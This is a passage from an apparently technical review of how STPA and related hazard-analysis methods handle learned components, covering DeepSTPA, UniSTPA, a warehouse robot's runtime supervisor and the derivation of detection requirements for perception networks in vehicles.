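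These figures contain a small counting error. In two cases the FMEA analyst wrote two entries for a hazard that the STPA analyst wrote as one, so the 13 shared FMEA entries match only 11 STPA entries. The corrected result is 11 shared hazards, 11 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. Of 30 distinct hazards, STPA found 22 and FMEA 19.

This is a modest lead for STPA, and it conflicts with the handbook's statement that in every comparison STPA found everything the traditional methods found. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods found similar types of hazard and complemented each other. STPA was clearly better at explaining causes, especially late or missing signals between components. FMEA had the advantage of ranking its results, by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability. But each method was applied by only one analyst, so the effect of the method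 is hard to separate from the analyst's skill. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had five years in research.

The STPA results include one hazard that bears directly on learned components, in which the collision controller receives wrong input from object detection. The analyst listed three causes: a corrupted signal, a delayed signal, and malfunctioning cameras or sensors. The list omits the case where the camera works but the detection software fails to recognise the person in its picture. The omission is understandable, because Sulaman and colleagues had deliberately assumed a simple detector, but it shows how easily an analyst can complete STPA's last step without considering a perception error of the kind that occurred in Tempe.

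Hazard counts are also a weak basis for comparing methods because analysts decide how finely to divide hazards. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) reports 176 hazards but only 27 unsafe control actions for a fully automated vehicle. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping hazards when there are more than about seven to ten, and would classify many of the 22 "hazards" in the braking study as causes.

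In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems, one of them an anti-lock brake. The students covered more of the software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it.

Carmakers can use more than one method. The German car industry association, VDA (2025), describes STPA alongside FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and others in a volume on risk analysis. *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies HAZOP and then STPA to a driverless shuttle bus. None of the comparisons so far tested whether a method finds hazards that come from training. That question motivated a survey two years after Sun, Li and Zio's study.

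### What 31 studies left out

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic survey of STPA applied to systems with learned components. They found 144 papers by searching titles and abstracts, and kept 31 after removing those that mentioned STPA only in passing, then duplicates and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning. The largest group, eleven by their table, concerns road vehicles. Others deal with ships, drones, cranes and robots that work beside people.

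According to the table, 17 of the 31 papers modified STPA or combined it with something else. Most of the changes have little to do with learning, so the count is not strong evidence that learned components need a different method. Some add security or privacy, and others join STPA to fault trees, model checking or a way of ranking options. An engineer might want any of these for ordinary software. One of the 17 presents a software tool for doing STPA, which is not really a modification of the method.

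The survey's selection criteria were also broad enough to include papers on "robotics and autonomous systems" as well as machine learning, and a paper on an autonomous vehicle need not analyse any of its learned components. The list includes a privacy analysis of a smart television. The survey is therefore better evidence of what analysts of autonomous systems usually do than of how well STPA works on neural networks.

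All 31 papers modelled the operation of the system, and only two, both on the safety and security of vehicles, also modelled its development. Qi and colleagues consider the lack of development models the first of two gaps in current practice. They argue that when an ordinary component misbehaves, information from its operation is normally enough to find the cause. With a learned component, the cause may be in the data, the training procedure or the design of the network, none of which appears in a control loop of sensors, controller, brakes and road.

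The contrast is slightly overstated. Mars Polar Lander's software contained no machine learning, yet nobody would have found the sentence missing from its specification by watching the lander operate. But engineers could read the lander's code and see what it would do. When a braking network fails to respond to a cyclist, investigators cannot find a comparable explanation in its weights, so they have to look at how the network was made.

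The second gap is a lack of detail in the control structure. In every paper Qi and colleagues surveyed, its smallest part was a whole component, so a neural network was a single box. They argue that this is enough for a component whose workings engineers understand, but that analysts could locate and fix problems in a network more effectively if they also modelled its layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output.

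### A brake trained by reward

Their extension, DeepSTPA, addresses both gaps by adding to the control structure. It keeps the ordinary loop and adds loops for four stages of machine learning: preparing the data, then training, evaluating and deploying the model. It also shows the layers inside the box that represents the network.

Qi and colleagues demonstrated DeepSTPA on a braking system trained by reinforcement learning, the method also used to train the Valkyrie's agents. The system uses a deep Q-network, which estimates Q(s, a) for each situation s and possible action a, such as braking hard or not braking. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from then on if the system takes that action. The system chooses the action with the highest estimate. During training, it tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts the estimates.

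The first stage here becomes "environment preparation", because there is no labelled dataset. Developers build the simulated traffic scenarios and write the reward function. In the training stage, they design the network and decide how often the system should try something new instead of the action it currently rates best. They also set up the replay buffer, a store of past experiences that the network learns from again. They then test the trained network in simulation or on real roads and install it in a car.

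The first example of an unsafe control action is a developer writing an incomplete reward function. As an invented example, suppose the penalty for a collision is 100 and nothing else counts. Let p be the probability that the car will crash unless it brakes, and assume that braking always prevents the crash. Not braking then has an expected reward of −100p, while braking has an expected reward of 0. A perfectly trained system would brake whenever p is above zero, including for a drifting plastic bag.

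If the developer adds a penalty of c for each unnecessary stop, braking has an expected reward of −c(1 − p), and the system should brake only when

p > c/(100 + c).

The threshold is about 1 per cent with a penalty of 1 and about 9 per cent with a penalty of 10. By setting the penalty, the developer has decided, perhaps without noticing, how likely a collision must be before the car brakes. In a conventional system, someone would probably have written that threshold into a requirement and asked others to review it. DeepSTPA is useful here because it puts the reward function on the diagram, where an analyst has to examine it.

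The other examples extend from the developer's settings down to the arithmetic in the network.

| Example from Qi and colleagues | Where it occurs | What it would be in plain STPA |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function is incomplete | Environment preparation | A developer's command to the training process |
| The hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, are wrong | Model training | A developer's command to the training process |
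| The braking component does not give the correct signal | Operation, whole component | A missing or wrong command, still without a context |
| The window or step of a convolutional layer is too large | Operation, inside the network | A design flaw that could cause a wrong command |
| The highest estimated Q differs from the true highest value | Operation, inside the network | A wrong estimate that could cause a wrong command |

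For the last of these, Qi and colleagues complete the remaining steps. They give four possible causes: the network performs badly in new situations, it has explored too little or too much, it needs too many examples to learn, or it received rewards too rarely. The matching requirements are to add variety to the training data, balance exploring with using known good actions, replay past experiences, and give intermediate rewards.

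The four requirements are too general. They are sensible advice for almost any reinforcement learning project, but none mentions a car, a speed or a distance, so an engineer could satisfy all four without knowing whether the car stops for a child. Some are also redundant, because the diagram already shows the replay buffer and the exploration policy.

The exploration policy could have provided a better example. A common policy, which Qi and colleagues recommend, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. Engineers normally switch this off after training. If they forgot, and the system made ten decisions a second with ε at 0.05, it would choose a braking command at random about once every two seconds. Leaving exploration on is a specific mistake that could clearly cause a collision, and the corresponding requirement, that ε must be zero in any car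 on the road, is easy to check.

### How the extension was evaluated

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA for systems with learned components. They base this on their own ratings of the two methods against six criteria adapted from Sun, Li and Zio. They judge that plain STPA identifies hazards and their causes "partially" and that DeepSTPA does so "comprehensively". They also rate DeepSTPA higher in cost and difficulty.

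These ratings are not evidence that the method works, because Qi and colleagues did not count the hazards that either method found or check in a simulator or on a test track whether any of them was real. The comparison was also uneven. They applied plain STPA to the control structure from Sun, Li and Zio's study, a minimal braking system with sensors, a controller and actuators, but applied DeepSTPA to a reinforcement learning system and drew its whole development. They reasoned that a method that models more control actions may find more unsafe ones, so the extra boxes and arrows practically guaranteed the result. They also applied DeepSTPA to an underwater vehicle that detects objects with a neural network, but published that case only on the project's website.

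A more convincing evaluation would be fairly easy to run for a system that learns in simulation. Researchers could train several braking networks and plant a fault in the development of each, such as a missing penalty or a set of scenarios without cyclists. They could then give the design documents to teams using either method and count the faults each team finds. To test the claims about layers, they could train the same network with different steps in the convolutional layer and compare the number of collisions.

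### Whether a layer gives commands

The braking system as a whole is a controller in STPA's sense. It has authority over the brakes and receives feedback about the car's speed and the objects ahead.

A convolutional layer slides a small window across an image or a similar grid of numbers and calculates one result at each position. The stride is the number of pixels the window moves each time. With a stride of four, an object eight pixels wide spans only about two positions, so the next layer receives little detail about it. That could well contribute to a missed pedestrian. But the layer is not a controller, because it has no authority over the next layer and can't withhold its output or send it late, and a developer fixed its stride before training began. Leveson and Thomas have a separate category for inputs and outputs that are neither control nor feedback, and the numbers that pass between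 layers belong there.

The difference between estimated and true Q-values is even less like a control action, because it is an error in the basis on which the system chooses its actions. The last step of plain STPA already covers both faults. In the slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) lists an inadequate control algorithm among the causes of unsafe control actions and mentions flaws in its creation and incorrect modification or adaptation. His later introduction to the method has the analyst complete sentences such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because …". An analyst could complete that one with "the training scenarios contained no cyclists at night".

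The label matters because an unsafe control action must include a context. "The stride is too large" doesn't specify when the stride is dangerous or what would be small enough. Qi and colleagues require a source, a type, an action and a context for each unsafe control action, but their example of a faulty layer has only the vague context of "real-world scenarios", and their hyperparameter example has none. Engineers can turn "the braking system does not command braking while the car is closing on a cyclist 30 metres ahead" into a test because it specifies the context.

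Analysis at this level may also be unable to find causes in practice. Qi and colleagues state that a larger window extracts less information, but this isn't generally true, and some successful image networks use very large windows. Engineers find out whether a given size harms a given network by training alternatives and comparing them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which deals with the most capable general-purpose models, applies STPA to the system in which a company deploys the model. It leaves the processes inside the model to interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs. That division of labour seems better for a brake as well.

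### Developers as controllers

The objection about training is stronger than the one about layers, but a defender of plain STPA has a good reply. Leveson and Thomas write that safety may be controlled through development processes as well as through design, and the control structure can extend upwards to managers and regulators. An analyst can therefore draw the developers above the braking system, with the network as the process they control. The developers act on the network by choosing data, writing reward functions and approving releases, and they receive feedback from tests and from cars on the road. Their process model is what they believe about the network and the traffic it will meet.

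The usual four types then apply without any new categories. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Example for the developers of a braking network |
|---|---|
| Command missing | The developers do not order retraining after reports that cars brake late for cyclists at night |
| Command given | The developers approve a network for release when it fails to detect people pushing bicycles |
| Command mistimed | The developers approve an update before the tests on older scenarios have finished |
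| Wrong duration | The developers stop collecting winter data before they have covered snow-covered roads |

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to an application that recommends hiking trails through a language model. In its control structure, data scientists control the model, and the analysed command is their decision to change the model's version or instructions. One unsafe control action is upgrading the model without thorough checks. This could happen if the data scientists trust the new version's general improvements and do not examine how it works with the service that supplies the trail information. A carmaker could make the same mistake when replacing a pedestrian detector with one that scores better on average.

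Hong and colleagues made only minor changes to STPA, mainly to consider more of the people a system might affect. They used a language model to suggest much of the content, then merged the resulting 1,159 hazards into 50. The example illustrates a position paper and doesn't test the method, but it shows that an analyst can include the people who change a model without inventing a new type of control loop.

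So the first gap that Qi and colleagues identified lies more in how analysts use STPA than in STPA itself, which gives some support to the weak form of the argument. But STPA allows analysts to model development without prompting them to, and in 29 of the 31 surveyed papers they did not. An analyst who starts with the usual diagram of sensors, controller and brakes may never think of the reward function. DeepSTPA may be most useful as a reminder to draw the control loops for development.

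The developers' loop also differs from most others because the effects of retraining are harder to predict than those of, say, a pilot's command to raise the nose of an aircraft. The developers' process model of the network is poor, so they depend heavily on feedback from tests. STPA can show that they need this feedback and that a release without it is unsafe, but it doesn't provide numerical requirements for how good the network must be.

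### Driving systems trained from end to end

The network in the braking system has a narrow task, but some companies and researchers now use end-to-end driving, in which everything between a car's sensors and its steering and brakes is trained together. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA to these systems and, like DeepSTPA, covers both the development process and the inside of the model. End-to-end systems can be monolithic, with a single model that turns sensor data directly into commands, or modular, with separate parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning that are trained jointly. *UniSTPA* analyses only modular systems.

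Their example is a function that drives a car on the highway and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. They divide the function's life cycle into five stages and look for unsafe control actions in each.

| Stage | One of the unsafe control actions |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Developers leave out traffic that weaves between lanes at ramps |
| Data preparation | The sensor data for bad weather at high speed are inadequate |
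| Closed-loop training | Training favours efficient cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | The validator overlooks conflicting paths in dense traffic |
| Deployment | The car does not ask the driver to take over when it leaves its operational design domain |

The paper lists 14 unsafe control actions, 11 of which arise before deployment, and traces some of these 11 to earlier causes. For instance, perception might miss small debris on the road because the training data contain too few examples, people labelled the examples badly, or the network extracts too little detail. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as a dedicated dataset for small obstacles. These requirements relate more directly to driving than the ones for the braking network, and an engineer could act on them.

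The evidence that UniSTPA improves on plain STPA is no better than it was for DeepSTPA. Kou and colleagues write that traditional methods would overlook these hazards, but they did not apply another method to the same function. They rate their own method "strong" for learning-based systems and plain STPA "moderate". They also classify plain STPA as a method for the later phases of development, whereas Leveson and Thomas say it is most efficient when used before the main design decisions. Some entries again confuse causes with commands. For example, an inaccurate prediction of another car's lane change is listed as a mistimed command.

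Leaving out monolithic systems avoids the hardest case. Without modules, the control structure has no separate boxes for perception, navigation and planning, and no unsafe control actions assigned to training each one. It has a single controller that receives sensor data and commands the steering, accelerator and brakes, with the developers and any driver still above it. As with the clinic door, an analyst can still complete the first three steps of STPA and identify unsafe control actions such as not braking while a cyclist is ahead.

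The last step becomes much harder. In a modular system, an engineer can check whether the perception module's output included the cyclist. A single network need not produce any such output. It presumably contains some internal trace of the cyclist, but the engineer may not know where to look for it, so it is difficult to tell whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist and responded badly. In Tempe, investigators could reconstruct the sequence second by second because the software recorded a class and a predicted path for each object.

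The loss also affects the three monitors that Kou and colleagues add as protection. These check the car's motion, the quality of its perception and its planned path. The motion monitor would still work in a monolithic system because it relies on measurements of the car itself. The perception monitor would have no perception output to check, and the path monitor would have no planned path, only the current command to the steering and brakes. A monitor would need its own way of detecting the cyclist to judge whether that command was safe.

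## A warehouse robot with learned perception, 2026

Perception is easier to analyse when it has its own box in the control structure and an output that engineers can record. Gianpiero Negri's *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) analyses a warehouse robot this way. Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the work in March 2026 at the same MIT workshop as the robotaxi fleet study.

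The slides describe a proposed framework still in development. Negri's team was working on the analysis, design and simulations, and had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month field trial with 120. Negri does not appear to have published results from either since. The slides conclude that the design satisfies all eight of its safety requirements, but neither the pilot nor the field trial had tested that conclusion.

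### The robot and its assumed weaknesses

The robot carries stock between storage and picking stations, day and night, in aisles where people also work. It travels at up to 2 metres per second, a fast walking pace. A lidar scans all round it, a forward-facing camera records colour and depth, and a neural network combines their data. A path planner chooses the route, and a motion controller drives and brakes. Separate safety logic checks for anything close by, but it can only let the robot continue or trigger an emergency stop. The human operator receives periodic logs.

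Negri assumed that this basic design can't detect unfamiliar input or a gradual loss of accuracy, slow down in proportion to the risk, or confirm that a safety command has arrived. The supervisor Negri added later does all of these things, so the assumptions made it likely from the start that the analysis would lead to one. The basic design may not match any robot that Amazon operates.

Negri chose STPA because the older machinery standards assume that designers can specify all behaviour in advance, list every fault and validate the machine once. In Negri's view, none of these assumptions holds for learned robots in fleets of a million or more. This is a reason to use system-level analysis, but it also counts against the strong form of the case for treating learned components like other software.

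### From an injured worker to a requirement

One chain runs through the whole analysis.

| Step | Entry, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Loss | A robot injures or kills a worker |
| Hazard | The robot touches a worker or comes too close |
| System constraint | The robot stays further from every person than its braking distance |
| Unsafe control action | The motion controller gives no stop command while a person is within braking distance |
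| Unsafe control action | The perception network gives a confident but wrong description of unfamiliar input |
| Scenario | Workers wear yellow vests, which the training data lacked |
| Requirement | The network detects at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 scenarios |

In the fifth row, Negri treats the perception network as a controller. Its command is the "world state update", the description of the surroundings that it sends to the rest of the robot's software. Analysts generally treat such a network as a source of feedback instead, so its mistakes appear only in the last step of STPA.

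Two of the nine unsafe control actions are faulty updates. One is the confident error in the table, and the other is an update based on a wrong position. The robot locates itself by comparing what it senses with a map, so if someone moves a stack of pallets, its estimate may be off by more than 20 centimetres. Negri lists this as an update that comes too late.

Strictly speaking, the update is not a command, because the network has no authority over the motion controller. Treating it as one is still easier to defend than treating a layer's stride as a command, since an update can be missing, wrong, late or cut short while the robot is running. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, finds the same errors without calling the update a command, by applying the four types to feedback and to every change in a controller's process model. But an analyst following Thomas looks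 for these errors only in the last step and may overlook them, as one analyst of automatic braking did. Negri's version puts the network's mistakes in the main table, where each one needs a requirement.

The entries could be more precise. Unfamiliar input is a cause, and it does no harm in an empty aisle. A stricter entry would be "the network reports a clear path while a person is within braking distance." Negri also uses only two of the four types for the update. No entry covers the network ceasing to report a person too soon, for example when a worker kneels beside a pallet.

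Negri adds that FMEA could hardly capture the two faulty updates. That claim seems too strong, because the York engineers had already extended FMEA to networks that miss or misclassify an object.

### A late stop and a missed worker

The robot stops too late in some of Negri's scenarios even though nothing has broken. In one, 15 people and 8 robots share a scene, and the total delay reaches 116 milliseconds although every component meets its specification. In another, a site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds. These are unsafe interactions in Leveson and Thomas's sense, and the second resembles the queue for Waymo's remote assistants.

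At top speed, the robot travels 4 centimetres during a 22-millisecond delay and 36 centimetres during a 180-millisecond delay. Assuming it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it then needs another metre to stop, so the longer delay adds about 30 per cent to the total stopping distance. Engineers can measure the delay, limit the number of robots or install faster computers.

They also need to word the requirement carefully. Negri's version requires a stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person, in 95 per cent of cases. Read literally, this doesn't limit how long the network takes to detect the person, which is the delay described in Negri's entry for a late stop. It also doesn't apply to anyone the network never detects.

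The network doesn't recognise workers in yellow vests, so the motion controller doesn't stop the robot for them. Negri classifies this scenario as "Flawed process model: no component failure".

The second half of that label is debatable. As with the clinic's camera network, missing a person violates the basic requirement, but the network may still meet its target, which here is to detect 98 per cent of hazards. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, writing that the training data "represent the specification". On that view, a network trained without any examples of yellow vests did not violate its specification, and the gap is in the specification itself, as it was with Mars Polar Lander.

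Whenever a robot overlooks a person, its process model is wrong, whether the reason is a dirty lidar, a dead camera or a gap in the training data. Calling the scenario a process-model flaw is therefore true but doesn't identify the cause. This makes Negri's conclusion that most of the scenarios involve process-model flaws and not hardware failures weaker than it sounds. One of the scenarios begins with a lidar whose signal slowly deteriorates.

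Thomas's treatment of Mars Polar Lander gives a fuller explanation. If the touchdown sensor worked as specified, an analyst can ask which input makes it signal a touchdown. The answer is vibration above a certain level, which engineers can design around. For the network, an analyst would have to identify which inputs make it report a clear aisle, and yellow vests are only one guess. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) makes the general point that engineers know the limits of learned perception much less well than those of traditional sensors.

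Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised explanations that replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts. Their example was complacency in people who supervise automation. An analysis that stops at "flawed process model" has the same weakness.

Negri also names a cause, a mismatch between the training data and the warehouse. Engineers could test this by training the same network with and without pictures of yellow vests and comparing how many people wearing them each version misses. Without such a test, the cause can be hard to establish.

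Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove a Honda, a Mazda and a Subaru at 40 km/h towards a mannequin at night. The Honda and the Mazda never braked when the mannequin wore black clothing with reflective strips at the joints, which help human drivers recognise a person, although both had slowed in at least some conditions when it wore plain black. The Subaru stopped in every trial except one with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline, but they could not say why the two cars failed to respond. They did not test strips on fluorescent clothing, which is what road workers wear. The motoring organisation AAA later tested four cars with the high-visibility clothing of roadside assistance crews. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the clothing's effect at night ranged from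 better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Kurzidem and colleagues found similar errors in a detector meant to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. When the detector misses someone because of a fire protection suit or other unusual clothing, they call it a "functional insufficiency". Whichever of the two terms engineers use, the usual remedy is to retrain the network on more pictures of people dressed that way, and the choice of term doesn't help them decide how many pictures are enough.

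### The supervisor

Negri's main addition is a runtime safety supervisor placed between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. It has three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar input, declining accuracy, delays and failing sensors. A predictor runs a virtual model of the robot to estimate the risk a few moments ahead. A decision engine then changes the robot's mode, reduces its speed or triggers an emergency stop. If the robot doesn't acknowledge a safety command within 10 milliseconds, the supervisor resends the command, up to three times. The operator sees the detection rate and delays in real time instead of reading logs afterwards.

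The graduated responses are a clear improvement on a choice between full speed and an emergency stop. A supervisor that can only stop the robot must either halt it for every doubtful reading or wait until the doubt is serious. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at top speed, which reduces the harm from a collision even if the network never detects the person.

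The supervisor is suited to problems that develop slowly. In one of Negri's scenarios, new lamps change the colour of the light, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months. Errors become more than four times as common although nothing breaks, and a monitor has weeks to detect the change.

In a sudden encounter, however, the robot may not slow down in time. Negri requires its speed to fall to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of the monitor detecting a problem. A robot that slows evenly from top speed over those two seconds travels 2.5 metres. If the monitor first detects a problem when a worker in a yellow vest is two metres ahead, the robot can reach the worker before it has finished slowing down.

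The monitor must also detect unfamiliar input, but a picture of a worker in a vest may look mostly like an ordinary aisle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 paper on methods for recognising input unlike the training data, warns that it is not simple to tell when complex surroundings have changed. Negri's acceptance test requires the robot to slow down for every fault engineers inject, so it covers only the faults they think of. Whether anyone can assure such a monitor depends largely on how much it relies on learned perception.

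Correcting perception while a system runs can still help. Miao and colleagues tested their own method in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where perception errors had made a car unsafe. It kept the car safe in 73 per cent of them and added 2.8 per cent to the average journey time in the corrected scenarios.

### A thousand permitted misses

The requirement most relevant to the yellow vests applies to the network, not the supervisor. The network must detect at least 98 per cent of hazards across 50,000 scenarios, so it can miss 1,000 hazards and still pass.

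The test is large enough to measure the average miss rate well. If the scenarios are independent and the network misses exactly 1,000, its true miss rate on such scenarios is very probably between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. But the average doesn't show which hazards the network misses. Suppose 750 of the scenarios contain a worker in a yellow vest. The network could miss all 750, plus 250 others, and still pass, even though Negri derived the requirement partly from the yellow-vest scenario. Separate minimums for different kinds of clothing, posture and lighting would help, at least for the kinds engineers have thought of.

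Checking several frames for the same person doesn't solve the problem either. On a deliberately difficult test set, Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people (about 25 per cent). They calculated that combining nine consecutive frames would bring the chance of missing someone in all nine below 1 in 100,000, because 0.2518 to the ninth power is about 0.000004. They acknowledge that this works only if the errors in the nine frames are independent, but clothing that causes the network to miss a worker in one frame can do the same in the next. They therefore added a conventional motion detector, which doesn't need to recognise a person but can miss one who stands still.

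The source of the 98 per cent figure is also unclear. If 40 robots in a warehouse each had to stop for a person 50 times a day, a 2 per cent miss rate would mean 40 misses a day. Most would probably hurt nobody, because people step aside or the safety logic stops the robot. Engineers can derive a detection threshold from the hazard if they estimate how often people cross a robot's path, how often a miss leads to contact and how much harm is tolerable, but Negri doesn't show such a derivation. The figures also seem provisional, because another requirement says a robot that has lost one of its sensors must detect at least 99 per cent of hazards, more than a robot with all its sensors working.

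In comparing the two designs, Negri states that the basic perception system achieves 98 per cent "through extensive training", but gives no test result. The planned evidence is a simulation, and the network may respond differently to a simulated yellow vest than to a real one. STPA traced the risk of injuring a worker to the network's miss rate, but somebody still has to show that this rate is low enough in a real warehouse. Negri asked the workshop for advice on validating AI-specific requirements.

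## Turning a hazard into a detection requirement for a lane-keeping network

Negri gave no derivation for the warehouse robot's 98 per cent target. Researchers at the University of York have published a derivation for lane centring, which steers a car along the middle of its lane. They start from the hazard of leaving the lane and end with accuracy figures for the network that detects lane markings. STPA can supply the starting point, but some engineers object that it gives too little attention to perception errors to supply the rest.

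### The perception objection and the reply

One part of the objection is that STPA's prompts are about commands, not descriptions of a scene. Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for analysing a whole vehicle, but they think a model of information flowing from part to part suits perception better. The four types of unsafe control action fit a lane-marking report that is missing, late or cut short. But a report can also give the wrong position for the marking or label a crack in the road as paint, and none of the four types prompts an analyst to consider those errors. According to Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, SAE's guide to STPA, J3187, similarly recommends fault trees or FMEA instead of STPA for subsystems.

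Molloy and McDermid also complain that engineers have no catalogue of the ways sensors and networks misperceive. They make this criticism of existing safety methods in general, including failure-based ones, and they knew of no established method for analysing a complete perception system built on machine learning.

The remaining complaint is that STPA gives no probabilities. This is true, and it fits Leveson's distrust of calculated risks, but it matters to anyone who defines risk by the frequency of harm, as the National Academies committee does. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, which they say offers minimal quantitative guidance. Their method divides a limit on the risk from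 the whole vehicle into numerical limits for perception. It treats errors about where an object is separately from errors about whether it exists, then divides the limits among components using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result.

Defenders of STPA can reply that its last step already covers perception errors. The diagram of causes in Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* includes inaccurate measurements, delayed or missing feedback, and an incorrect process model. If a network reports a crack as a lane marking, the analyst can record that false feedback led to an error in the steering controller's process model, which now places the lane too far left. Analysts can also add their own prompts. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, has an appendix of guidewords for the causes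 that STPA looks for, and another with the results of a HAZOP.

This reply refutes the claim that STPA leaves out perception errors. It is weaker on the missing catalogue, because an analyst prompted to consider "measurement inaccuracies" knows where to look but not what to look for. The analyst who listed broken cameras but no detection errors for automatic braking had the same step available. Thomas (2025) acknowledges part of the problem in *Developing STPA Scenarios*. His goals there include more guidance for beginners who get stuck, a fixed structure for scenarios like the one for unsafe control actions, and a way to find gaps, but none of this supplies a probability.

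### Guidewords for a description of the road

Molloy and McDermid went back to HAZOP to fill the gap in the prompts. They assume that a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle already exists, and they look for the causes of those hazards inside its perception. Specifically, they look for a "hazardous internal system state", in which the system's model of its surroundings or of itself differs significantly from reality. The difference has to be significant because every such model lags a little behind the world and has limited precision. In STPA's terms, such a state is a dangerous error in the process model.

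They kept most of the classical guidewords, gave them meanings suited to perception, and added "intermittent" for objects that the system identifies, loses and identifies again. Uber's software did something similar in Tempe when it kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. Their analysis includes the following entries for lane markings.

| Guideword | What perception reports | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
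| Not | No lane markings | The car cannot position itself in the lane |
| More | More markings than there are | The car follows a path that does not match the lane |
| Less | Fewer markings than there are | The car follows a path that does not match the lane |
| Other than | Something else as a lane marking | The car drives on the hard shoulder or in a cycle lane |
| Intermittent | Markings in some images but not in others | The car steers erratically |

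The entries are realistic. Molloy and McDermid show the output of a system that was meant to detect the painted centre lines of runways and taxiways but also detected the joints between concrete slabs. They also show a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. An analyst who works through the guidewords is more likely to think of such cases than one who has only the phrase "incorrect feedback".

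The method is less helpful for identifying causes. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears as a possible cause of all five deviations in the table, and it explains as little as the label "flawed process model" did for the warehouse robot. The guidewords also don't cover how long an error lasts, which matters most for lane centring. STPA covers duration for commands, through its fourth type of unsafe control action. Molloy and McDermid analyse one kind of sensor at a time and leave failures that affect several sensors together for later work. They illustrate the method but don't measure whether it finds more hazards than another method.

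### Handing a requirement to the network's developers

STPA can be applied at the level of a network. At SAFECOMP 2022, Celik, Cârlan and others presented a study that used it to derive safety requirements for a learned pedestrian detector in a collision avoidance system. Nouri and colleagues criticise the study because its control structure also had to include the driver's display and the actuators, which they consider a distraction from the detector.

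Those other parts do affect which errors are dangerous. For example, a missed pedestrian matters less if a second sensor can trigger the brakes. But Nouri and colleagues want a smaller diagram for a practical reason. Carmakers often buy perception systems from suppliers, and 12 of the 14 safety experts the researchers interviewed said the two sides do not share full technical information. Eight said suppliers usually lack the complete list of driving scenarios, without which they can't identify the hazards.

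Nouri and colleagues therefore propose a version of STPA for suppliers. The supplier skips the losses and hazards, starts from the carmaker's requirements, and draws only its own part of the system. For a camera-based detector, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. When experts saw both versions without being told which was new, 11 of the 14 recommended the smaller one for such a supplier. This is evidence that the smaller version is convenient, but nobody compared the hazards found with each version. The supplier's analysis also depends heavily on the requirements it receives. A supplier told to detect pedestrians "reliably" cannot work out how reliable the vehicle needs the detector to be.

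The University of York has published guidance for both autonomous systems and their learned components. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE) has eight stages for the whole system, and in the fourth, engineers divide its safety requirements among the components. *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) has six stages for a learned component. It describes how to refine and meet the component's requirements, and how to assemble the resulting evidence into a safety case.

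Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) conclude in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that neither document explains in detail how to write a good safety requirement for a network, or how to show that it follows from the requirement above it. This criticism comes partly from an insider, since Hawkins helped write both documents.

### The missing link

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in safety cases. They quote a template with a vehicle-level claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles and a component-level claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. The template doesn't explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

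A calculation links the hazard to the detection requirement. For each dangerous driving situation, engineers work out which sequence of perception errors would cause a crash. They then multiply three numbers: how often the situation occurs, how often the detector makes that sequence of errors in it, and how often a crash follows. They break down the second number by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain, until they reach an error rate for single frames that they can measure in tests. The tests ignore irrelevant errors, such as missing a parked car that is nowhere near the vehicle's path.

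Salay and colleagues tried this for a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A lidar-based detector processes ten frames a second, and a tracker keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In simulation, an interruption in braking became dangerous after 0.48 seconds at the earliest, or five more frames. For braking to be interrupted dangerously, the detector therefore has to miss the car at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames.

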